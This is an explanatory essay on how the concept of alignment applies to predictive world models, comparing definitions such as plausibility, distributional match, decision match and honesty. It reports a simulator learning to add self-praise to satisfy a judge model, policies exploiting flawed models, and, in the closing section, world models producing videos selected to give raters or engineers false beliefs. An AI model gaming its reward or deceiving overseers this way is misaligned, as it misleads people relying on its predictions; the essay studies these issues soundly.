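# What alignment means for a predictive world model

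## World models and instruction-following language models

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of a robot, program or person. The environment can be a kitchen, a road, a video game or a computer terminal. Engineers use world models to train and test robots without risking hardware, to try out plans before carrying them out, and to generate scenes that people can walk around in. An instruction-following language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, instead responds to requests.

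Researchers developed the concept of AI alignment mostly with assistants and agents in mind. An aligned system, as the term is commonly used, tries to do what some person intends. A world model predicts the next camera image from the current one and a motor command. It is unclear what would count as obeying or disobeying in that task, so "aligned" either needs a new meaning for world models or does not apply to them.

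### One step, then many

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, use a notation broad enough to cover nearly everything that goes by the name. Write $o$ for an observation and $a$ for an action. The history at time $t$ is everything so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, o_t)$. Leaving out extra context such as a language prompt, a world model is a conditional distribution over the next $H$ observations:

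$$p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H} \mid h_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$$

The actions come from outside, typically from a policy, which is a rule or trained system that chooses actions from what it observes. Take a robot arm reaching for a mug, with invented numbers:

1. The history holds a few camera images of an open gripper ten centimetres above the mug. The policy proposes "down ten centimetres".
2. The model turns history and action into a distribution over the next image. Most of the probability goes to images with the fingers on either side of the handle, and a little to images where a finger knocks the rim. The program draws one image at random from this distribution, and the fingers are around the handle.
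3. The drawn image joins the history as if a camera had taken it. The policy proposes "close". Now the model gives 80% to a firm grip and 20% to a slip, and the draw comes out as a firm grip.
4. The policy proposes "up twenty centimetres", and the next image shows the mug in the air.

This chain of predictions, each fed back in as input for the next, is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of the one-step probabilities. If an engineer runs the procedure a thousand times, the share of rollouts that end with the mug in the air estimates how often the policy would succeed.

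After the first step of a rollout, no new camera images correct the model's errors. If a finger passes through the handle in step 3, step 4 starts from a physically impossible state. If each step independently has a 99% chance of staying physically sound, a rollout of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of doing so. Yu and colleagues therefore separate open-loop tests, where the model predicts from a real history, from closed-loop tests, where a policy acts on the model's own output. They note that many models perform well in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones.

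### The main kinds

Latent dynamics models compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model". Their system paired a model of this kind with a controller. The predictions have to be accurate enough to guide the controller's actions, but they don't have to be images.

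Video generators predict pixels. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), developers typically first train a model to make video from text, then continue training it on recordings paired with robot actions so that it responds to motor commands. The robotics benchmark *WorldPhy* (2026) treats Cosmos 3, MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and HunyuanVideo as world models, though several are better known as tools for making clips.

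A generator becomes an interactive simulator when it runs fast enough to respond to a user's movements. Google DeepMind announced its current interactive simulator, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It produces a navigable scene with sound in real time. Google opened it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a related generator for text, images, video and 3D. Given photographs of a house, Atlas reconstructs what they show and makes up the rest, so it makes up less when it has more photographs.

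Some models predict representations and never decode them into pixels. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and the model predicts the vector of the future image. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) gives V-JEPA 2 as an example that extends to robot planning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the argument for this design to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The argument is that predicting pixels uses capacity on lighting and texture. However, nobody can check a predicted vector by looking at it.

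Language models can do the same job for software. A language world model reads a description of an environment, the interaction so far and the latest command, then writes what the environment would return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, covers seven domains, including terminals, web search, Android phones and desktop operating systems, and draws on more than ten million recorded interaction trajectories. One advantage of text, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), is that people can read, edit and verify the simulated dynamics. But the visible text is only part of the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the machine but may print nothing informative.

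Researchers disagree about which of these should be called world models, but all of them fit the formula above if "observation" can also mean a compressed observation.

### What follows an action and what an action causes

World models learn mostly from recordings in which somebody chose the actions for a reason. Suppose the person operating a robot arm gripped hard whenever the mug was full, and the camera could not see inside the mug. In the logs, hard grips go with slow, heavy lifts. A model that fits these logs perfectly will predict a heavy lift after any hard grip. If a planner uses the model to predict what happens when the arm grips an empty mug hard, the prediction will be wrong, even though the model has no measurable error on the data.

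In causal inference notation, the observational prediction $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ describes what tends to follow when the logs contain action $a_t$. The interventional prediction $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t))$ describes what follows when someone sets the action to $a_t$, regardless of why it is usually taken. Planning requires the interventional prediction. *Do-JEPA* (2026) shows that ordinary tests are poor at revealing a gap between the two. In its synthetic benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action takes effect in the scene.

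*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, proves that the two agree for a single step under four assumptions. The first two are close to formalities: an imposed action has the same effect as the same action in the logs, and imposing it changes nothing else directly. The other two are more demanding. The third is no hidden confounding, which means that once the recorded history is fixed, the logged action carries no further information about what would happen. The full mug breaks this condition. The fourth, called positivity, is that the action has some positive probability in that situation in the logs.

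More data of the same sort does not fix a failure of positivity. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that two environments can produce identical logs and still respond differently to an action that the recorded policy never chose. In the paper's construction, one informative experiment is enough to identify the real environment.

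A third question, which an engineer may ask after a near miss, is what would have happened in that same episode if the car had braked. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) shows that answering it also requires information revealed later in the episode, such as the fact that the pedestrian was running. A model that conditions only on the earlier history averages over all the pedestrians who fit that history.

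Even without considering values or intentions, "accurate" is ambiguous for a world model, because a model can be right about its records but still wrong about the choices people consult it on.

### What the training score measures

Developers train a predictor by comparing its output with what happened next. For text the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual continuation. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. If the mug slips 30% of the time and the model gives slipping the probability $p$, the expected loss is

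$$-0.3 \log p - 0.7 \log(1-p),$$

which has its minimum at $p = 0.3$. Video models mostly learn by denoising: the model recovers a real clip from a version to which the developers have added noise. The target is again a recording, although *GroundedDream* (2026) observes that this objective is less effective at capturing physical dynamics, and adds a further training stage to correct for it.

An instruction-following model also starts out as a predictor, called a base model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. It then goes through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization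 (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

Here the score reflects what graders prefer rather than how often an answer occurs. Suppose graders like answer A better than answer B, with rewards $r_A > r_B$. If the model gives A with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, which is highest at $p = 1$. In practice developers add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $p_{\text{base}}$, and the best distribution is then proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, a reward gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ raises A to about 95%. The training has worked correctly, but the 95% is no longer an estimate of how often anything occurs.

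### "Trying to do what H wants"

Much of the alignment field still starts from a definition by the researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns A's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes H likes them is aligned but mistaken. Christiano gave the same account in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), calling it "intent alignment".

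The definition assumes a principal, H, whose wishes count. It also assumes that those wishes reach the system somehow, normally as an instruction, and that the system has an aim, since it must be trying to do something.

A plain predictor has no principal in this sense. Developers, robot operators and people who appear in the scene all have a stake in its output, but neither its input nor its loss identifies one of them as the principal. It also receives no instructions. A robot command such as "close the gripper" is only a premise for a world model's prediction, so if the gripper would jam, the correct output is a jammed gripper. Simulators that take text prompts are a partial exception, because a user who asks for a beach and gets a forest can complain, as a chatbot's user could, that the model didn't follow the instruction. But the user hasn't asked for a ball to roll on that beach in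 any particular way.

The aim is the hardest of these to settle. The fact that training minimised a predictor's prediction error does not show that the predictor aims at low prediction error. Christiano warned against this kind of inference in general, arguing that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness but it would be wrong to conclude that fitness motivates them. The training loss also cannot prove that a large predictor has no aims. Christiano conceded that nobody knows quite how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system, and that it may not be meaningful to ask whether very weak systems are aligned.

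The definition also fits world models poorly because it excludes faults of knowledge or ability, such as when a rollout shows a mug sinking through a table. Applied strictly, it would class almost everything that can go wrong with a world model as a failure of competence rather than alignment.

### What tuning does to prediction

The difference between predictors and assistants matters partly because preference training can change a model's predictions, so tuning a world model to be agreeable could make it less accurate. The evidence comes from language models, where researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version.

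*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with and without RLHF by measuring how much probability each gave to real text from nine collections. The RLHF models did consistently worse, even on the kind of chat data their tuning had targeted. Further training both versions on the test texts did not close the gap. On their own output, the RLHF models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggested a reason beyond poor tuning, which is that a model has to make its own later words predictable to write a long, coherent answer. It therefore narrows the range of possible continuations, which a predictor of other people's text has to keep open.

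The other older finding concerns calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the observation that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even where accuracy improves.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but it also raised calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the question in a chat format raised calibration error by another 2.7 points. On a harder test, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration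 Trade-off* (2025) found calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.07 for base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for their tuned versions.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain the calibration of base models in terms of the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and a long training run should already have made such an easy improvement. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. Preference training does not guarantee this calibration. In one family of Mistral models, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly worse.

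Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, attribute some of the damage to an earlier stage of training. They asked models to produce random outcomes with given probabilities and measured the distance between the result and the target, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For the OLMo 2 family, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a last round of reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning also did harm in this test. The two results are compatible, because confidence about trivia and the ability to draw at random are different things. Further training on ordinary text and code did no such damage. GPT-4o could still describe a 70/30 split correctly when asked, yet when told to sample from it, it gave the same answer in all 200 calls.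 A rollout consists of draws, so the description cannot replace them unless someone builds a separate sampler around it.

Many environments include people, so it matters whether tuned models predict people well. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games of several rounds. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Tuned models did better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and on simple lotteries. The researchers think tuning pulls predictions toward how people ought to play, which works until the players have a history and start to retaliate. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) also found that tuned models predicted people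 less well, across experiments with about 208,000 participants. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Training after the first stage can also improve a predictor. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour, and it predicted people better than before, including on tasks outside its training set. Reinforcement learning can help too if the reward is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) supplements the reward for a correct answer with a term based on the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probability and outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model whose reward was a proper scoring rule had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error on 965 held-out questions than the model it started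 from. These experiments suggest that the effect of further training depends on whether it rewards matching outcomes or pleasing a judge. They mostly use open models of modest size, since the comparison needs a public base version, and they do not directly measure what preference tuning does to a video model.

### Roles, not media

World models can generate text as well as video, so the medium does not distinguish them from instruction-following language models. Qwen-AgentWorld is a language model whose system prompt instructs it to act as a Linux terminal. One example prompt specifies a machine with 2 GB of free disk space on which a large installation must fail, so the correct output is the error message. An assistant given the same request would look for a way to make the installation work.

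Its training also shows that a predictor can pick up an assistant's bad habits. In the last stage, a judge model scored each predicted output for qualities such as factuality and realism, and this score made up 90% of the reward. The model learned to add self-praise to the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The Qwen Team countered this with rule-based checks of correctness and stricter instructions for the judge.

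Developers of video models have begun to use preference training. *WorldReward* (2026) builds a reward model to match human judgments of motion, appearance and how well the video follows camera commands, and uses it to tune camera-controlled world models. The results of such training depend greatly on what people are asked to judge. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of a maze in which a flawed world model lets an agent pass through walls. People who rate how well the agent does may prefer a run through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner. Their ratings would then encourage model exploitation, where optimisation finds a policy that does well in the model and badly in reality. People who rate whether the motion is physically possible would reject that run, and *RENEW* trains on this second kind of rating.

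Other scores fall between outcome and preference. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues train text world models so that a fixed reference agent assigns its next recorded action about the same probability after the predicted state as after the real one. The predicted state can then differ from the real one in ways that have little effect on that probability.

A policy chooses actions and is scored on how well things go, while a world model predicts what an action will lead to and, in the simplest case, is scored only on accuracy. The same weights can do both. World-action models predict a scene and generate robot actions, and the Qwen Team found that world-model training, used as a warm-up for agents, improved results on seven agent benchmarks. Once such a model chooses actions on someone's behalf, it has a principal and a task, and Christiano's question applies to it as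 usual.

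## Six candidate definitions of an aligned predictor

Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, and a predictor may not be trying to do anything. Researchers have proposed standards that could replace it, or have built tests and designs that presuppose one. Few of them use the word "aligned", and they disagree about what to judge: a single predicted future, the odds across many futures, the choices that follow from the predictions, how the model reached its answers, the content of the world it generates, or the system around it.

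### Physical plausibility

The simplest standard applies to one predicted future at a time. Let $x$ be the starting observation, $a$ the action and $\tau$ a predicted future, such as a ten-second video. Write $\Phi(x,a)$ for the set of futures that physical law allows from that start. A model $M$ meets the standard if every future it can produce belongs to the set:

$$P_M(\tau \in \Phi(x,a) \mid x, a) = 1$$

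In practice, a judge grades how well a video obeys physics, and the video passes if its grade is high enough. Benchmark builders come closest to holding this view. In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) classify VideoPhy and T2VPhysBench as tests of plausibility and note that such tests usually score each video separately.

Plausibility is too weak to serve as the whole definition of an aligned predictor, because it judges each output separately. A video of a coin landing heads is plausible, so a generator that shows heads fifty times out of fifty meets the standard every time, although it is badly wrong about coins. Plausibility is still a good filter, because a judge can apply it to a scene nobody has ever repeated, without knowing any odds, and because one impossible frame can spoil everything after it in a rollout.

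### Distributional match

Pu and colleagues propose a standard they call probabilistic alignment. They sort a model's futures by how they end. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the list of possible end results, $p_M(y \mid x,a)$ the share of the model's futures that end in result $y$, and $q(y)$ the true probability of $y$. The weaker form, support alignment, requires the model to produce every result on the list at least sometimes. The stronger form requires $p_M = q$. The usual measure of the shortfall is the total variation distance:

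$$\mathrm{TV}(p_M, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \left| p_M(y \mid x,a) - q(y) \right|$$

If a model shows heads 70% of the time for a fair coin, the distance is half the sum of 0.2 and 0.2, which is 0.2. For the all-heads generator, it is 0.5. The sum is halved because it counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in surplus. The model's probability for any event defined on these end results is wrong by at most this distance.

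The match has to hold for each starting state separately. An upright pencil should fall left half the time and a left-leaning pencil every time, so a model that has learned only how often pencils fall left overall will get at least one of these cases wrong. None of the eleven video generators that Pu and colleagues tested met this standard consistently.

Distributional match is hard to test because $q$ is seldom known. Symmetry gives the odds for a coin or a spinner, but not for a bowling ball or a flipped bottle. Pu and colleagues therefore use support alignment for 25 of their 50 scenes, since it needs only the list of possible results. Robot engineers can estimate $q$ by repeating the real action, but a hundred trials of a grasp that works 60% of the time still leave a standard error of about five percentage points. One can reply that a standard may be correct even where nobody can measure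 it, and that we have no reason to trust a model on bottles if it fails on coins. A second weakness, which Pu and colleagues acknowledge, is that sorting by end result reveals little about the path that led there.

### Decision match

People who use a world model to choose between policies may not care about most of what it predicts. For them the natural standard is that the model ranks policies in the order that reality does. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy $\pi$ can expect in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total it can expect in the model. Over some set of policies $\Pi$, decision match requires

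$$\hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

A stricter relative of this idea has a worked-out theory. In reinforcement learning, a value function $v$ assigns each state a number, typically the reward an agent can still expect from there. Planners refine these numbers through Bellman updates. The new value of a state is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ and averaged over the policy's actions and the model's predictions $p$:

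$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

The model's predicted states affect the update only through the average of $v(s')$. Suppose $v$ is 1 when the robot is holding the mug and 0 when it isn't. A model may predict the mug upside down, as a grey cube, or sunk halfway into the robot's wrist. As long as it predicts the right rewards and the right probability that the mug is held, it is value equivalent to reality, even though it would fail any test of physical plausibility. Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero, a game-playing program from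 DeepMind, as an example of the principle. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the benefit as being able to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) reaches a similar position by a different route and includes video generation systems in a list of what world models should not be.

The argument for giving up realism is that models have limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood model, which best fits the data, may not be value equivalent even when another model in the same class is. The best fit is a compromise across everything in the data, including details that are irrelevant to planning. The researchers also tested this on small problems. They recorded what happened under random actions, trained one model for likelihood and one for value equivalence under the same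 size limit, learned a policy inside each, and ran both policies in the real environment. In a maze of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, the policies from value-equivalent models did better in every setting shown, and the margins were widest where the size limit was tightest.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that safety depends on how a model ranks policies rather than on the exact values it assigns them. It calls a model exploitable if some pair of policies has $J(\pi) > J(\pi')$ while $\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$. A tie in the model does not count as a reversal, so a model that values all policies equally is unexploitable. The paper labels such a model "trivial", and it doesn't help in choosing between policies.

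Decision match holds only for the policies and goals the designer included. If the owner of the mug later starts to care about chips in the glaze, a model built around whether the mug is held may contain nothing about glaze. Grimm and colleagues show that as the designer adds policies and goals, fewer models remain equivalent to reality, until only the true one is left. One policy for each available action is enough to cover all policies, but covering all goals takes as many independent functions as there are states. In a toy problem with ten states and two actions, the unknown transition probabilities have 180 free dimensions. Two policies and five functions cut this to at most 100, and two policies and ten functions cut it to zero. A kitchen has no short list of states, so covering every goal there would take far more functions. Enlarging the sets also concedes a good deal, because a model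 that is value equivalent for every goal is a perfect model, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary.

### Honesty

A model could also count as aligned because of how it arrives at its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-workers hold this view about a proposed system called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor $Q$ that gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The target is

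$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior, meaning the probabilities assumed before any evidence, and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records. The answer may depend on the prior, the data and the type of model. It may not depend on what anyone will do after hearing it.

An engineer can check calibration against outcomes, but being non-strategic is a counterfactual property. A non-strategic predictor would give the same answer if the answer's effects changed and the evidence did not. An honest predictor may forecast that a gloomy report will make a factory close, even when the report is its own, but it is no longer honest if it changes the report because the factory might close.

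To ensure this, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of using a prediction. They say RLHF violates this requirement because it rewards outputs for their effect on human raters. They would also rewrite most training text from "x" to "someone claimed x", with the source and date attached, so that the predictor learns to explain persuasion and boasting instead of imitating them.

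A predictor can meet this definition and still be badly wrong, because an honest predictor may have poor data. Bengio and colleagues expressly leave honest mistakes and deliberate misuse outside the scope of their safety argument. The harms they have in mind require many errors in the same direction, and they prove, under assumptions, that their kind of training is unlikely to produce such a pattern. They also add a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted harm from giving it is too high. This is a serious answer to the fear of a scheming predictor, but it offers much less protection against accidents caused by poor data, such as a robot dropping a knife because its predictor was trained on too few recordings of knives.

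### Conformity to human values

*From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of model. Its "true world model" keeps running when the user leaves, contains many agents with their own goals, and develops in unscripted ways. The paper says the model's "generating process must align with human values". It calls the alignment problem "squared" once the world contains a society, because the designer has to align both the laws of the world and what its inhabitants do under them. For example, a few traders in a simulated town might corner the water supply even if every rule is fair.

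Bai and colleagues offer no test. One way to make the idea precise is to let $G$ be the set of futures that satisfy an agreed list of values, and to require

$$P_M(\tau \in G \mid x, a) \geq 1 - \delta$$

for some small tolerance $\delta$. Written like this, the definition plainly conflicts with distributional match. Wherever real life meets the list less often than $1-\delta$, a model with the true odds breaks the rule, and a model that keeps the rule has the wrong odds. Real drivers run red lights. A driving model without such drivers would be a pleasant place, and a policy trained there would never learn to watch for them.

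Bai and colleagues reply in the same paper that a world that generates its own history has no outside record to misrepresent, so they would judge its truth by whether it is logically, causally and narratively coherent. That standard seems right for a game or a virtual town, but it fails when someone applies a result from the generated street to a real one, and the same generator may be used for both. The paper also does not discuss who chooses the list behind $G$.

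### Alignment of the whole system

On the last view, a predictor taken alone is neither aligned nor misaligned. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent built from separate modules, in which the world model does nothing but predict. When the agent plans, it goes through a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state $s[0]$.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
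3. The world model predicts the states $s[1], \dots, s[T]$ that would follow.
4. A cost module scores each state and adds up the total, $F = \sum_t C(s[t])$.
5. The actor revises the sequence until the total is low, carries out the first action or two, and the loop begins again.

The cost has two parts, $C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$. The trainable part, $TC$, forecasts future costs. The intrinsic cost, $IC$, covers things such as overloaded joints, dangerous heat or a nearby person in pain, and LeCun says it determines the basic nature of the agent's behaviour. He argues that $IC$ must be immutable, or the agent could drift toward bad behaviour. If someone reversed the sign of a term that penalises breakage, the same world model would guide a robot that smashes mugs. Even with fixed terms, the protection is incomplete, because $IC$ is a weighted sum of those terms and another module, the configurator,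 sets the weights. A fixed term can therefore still count for very little.

In the 2026 lecture, LeCun adds guardrail costs, which apply to the predicted states alongside the task cost. His company, AMI Labs, likewise describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems that combine a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies, with a proof, how reliably the AI stays within the specification. The certificate holds relative to the world model. The model need not describe everything, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the range of possible dangers. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list possible actions without assigning probabilities, and that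 the verifier check the system against each one. This deliberate pessimism differs from distributional match, which treats an overstated risk like any other error.

They also grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide, from level 0 (none) upwards. Trained black-box simulators, which include most video-based world models, are at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way to reach higher levels. The agent would build a symbolic abstraction alongside its predictive model, and a verifier would reason about the abstraction. Scientist AI belongs here too, since it puts any agency into separate code that the honest predictor only gates.

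All of these safeguards depend on predictions. If the world model leaves the knife out of the drawer, the cost for knives stays at zero and the verifier certifies a plan to reach inside. And the world may simply be too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to that:

- A verifier can take doubt about the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of steps grows, just as a rollout does.
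- An AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible.
- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down.

The last answer is the most convincing. The second shows that an accurate model could exist inside a machine, but not that people could audit it, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where humans are involved. Their own requirement that the model cover all relevant effects applies to the predictor. So even if alignment is a property of the whole system, somebody still has to say what makes the predictor good enough.

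### Four models of two grasps

An example with invented numbers shows how much the definitions can conflict. A robot can pick up a mug with grasp A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or grasp B, which succeeds 70%. Four world models predict the results. Model 1 always shows a physically plausible success. Because there are only two possible results, the total variation distance is the gap between the predicted and true success rates.

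| Model | Predicted success (A, B) | Physically plausible? | Distance from truth (A, B) | Average distance | Grasp with the higher prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | Yes | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.35 | Tie |
| 2 | 50%, 60% | Unknown | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 66%, 64% | Unknown | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 | A |
| 4 | 30%, 35% | Unknown | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.325 | B |

Only model 1 has a definite result on plausibility, because we can't tell from the other models' percentages what their videos look like. For example, every video from model 2 might show fingers passing through the handle.

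No model achieves distributional match. Model 3 comes closest and model 1 is furthest from it. Model 1 also fails support alignment because it never shows a dropped mug.

The models rank differently when judged by the decisions they lead to. Models 2 and 4 lead the robot to choose grasp B, although model 4 is wrong by 30 points or more. Model 3 leads it to choose grasp A, which means about 100 extra dropped mugs in every 1,000 attempts. Model 1 is unexploitable in the sense defined above, but it gives no reason to prefer either grasp, and a robot that broke the tie with a coin would succeed 65% of the time. If the value function marks success, none of the four models is value equivalent to reality, because that would require predicting exactly 60% for grasp A and 70% for grasp B.

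Model 4's good result depends on which options the robot has. Suppose the robot can also hand the job to a person, and the owner considers this as good as a 50% chance of success. Both grasps actually have a higher chance than that, but model 4 predicts a lower chance for both, so the robot always hands the job over. With model 2, it still chooses grasp B.

Honesty is the hardest to score. None of the models is calibrated when each forecast is checked separately. But engineers often test calibration by grouping forecasts into bins ten points wide, and model 3's two forecasts both fall between 60% and 70%. If the robot tries each grasp equally often, the average forecast and the success rate in that bin are both 65%, so model 3 would pass the test perfectly even though it recommends the wrong grasp.

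The table doesn't show whether any of these models is non-strategic. Model 4's forecasts may be too pessimistic because its recordings came from a robot with a worn gripper, which would be an honest mistake. Or its developers may have rewarded forecasts that got operators to step in, in which case the same two numbers would be dishonest in Bengio's sense. Only the training history could distinguish these cases.

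### From perfect prediction to error

Suppose a model gave every complete future its true probability, for every starting state and every action someone might impose. It would satisfy plausibility, because impossible futures would get probability zero. Its forecasts would be calibrated, and it would satisfy decision match for any goal, because every policy would score the same in the model as in reality. A model that matches reality only on end results could still predict impossible events along the way, and it is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only for goals that depend on how things end.

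Most of these implications do not hold in reverse. The all-heads generator is plausible but has the wrong odds. A model that predicted 65% for both grasps would be calibrated if the robot used them equally often. Its average distance would be only 0.05, less than that of any model in the table, but it would not distinguish between the grasps. Decision match implies a match with the true distribution only in the limit that Grimm and colleagues describe, where the values agree for all policies and all functions.

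Perfect prediction also doesn't settle every question about alignment. An accurate model of a cruel place shows cruelty, and an accurate model makes a planner with a bad objective more effective. Accuracy doesn't fully guarantee honesty either. When a forecast influences the event it predicts, several different forecasts might each come true, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the model gives.

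Once there are errors, even the definitions that perfect prediction would satisfy together come apart. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the model's errors on the two grasps. The gap that the planner sees is

$$\hat J(B) - \hat J(A) = \left[ J(B) - J(A) \right] + \left[ e_B - e_A \right].$$

Grasp B's true lead is 10 points. Model 2 is 10 points too low on both grasps, so its errors cancel. Model 4's errors are −30 and −35, which cut the lead by 5 points but leave B ahead. Model 3's errors are +6 and −6, which cut the lead by 12 points and reverse the order. The choice of grasp depends on how much the errors differ, while distributional match depends on how large they are. If no error exceeds $\epsilon$, a model is guaranteed to rank two policies correctly only when their true values differ by more than $2\epsilon$. An optimiser that compares thousands of nearly equal policies will encounter many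 gaps smaller than that. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore offers a relaxed definition, which a model can satisfy within a limited planning horizon.

Improving a model by one standard can make it worse by another. Suppose a video model has the odds for grasp A exactly right, with 60% successes and 40% slips, but 5% of its success videos and half of its slip videos look physically wrong. If a developer discards every implausible video, 57 successes and 20 slips remain out of each 100 videos. The remaining videos are all plausible, but 74% of them show a success, when the true rate is 60%.

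## Theoretical arguments on whether a predictor can deceive

One argument for trusting predictors is that they have no motive to deceive. Training rewards a predictor for matching what happened, so giving someone a false belief doesn't increase its reward. The argument is partly right, but it depends on what counts as deception and on whether predictions can affect what happens next.

### Misleading and deceptive output

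An output is misleading if it causes a false belief or a bad choice, whatever the reason. It is deceptive if training or planning selected it because it causes a false belief.

Suppose a world model generates a video of a robot arm lifting a wet glass that would slip in reality. The model could produce the same video for different reasons. The training recordings may have contained few wet glasses, in which case the video is misleading but not deceptive. Or people may have rated videos during fine-tuning and given high marks to grasps that looked secure but weren't. Training then favoured such videos because of the false belief they produced in the raters, so the video is deceptive even if the model has no internal representation of raters or beliefs. Or the model may plan, and output the video because an engineer who believes it will approve the robot. That would also be deceptive, and more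 dangerous, because a planner can adapt when the engineer becomes suspicious.

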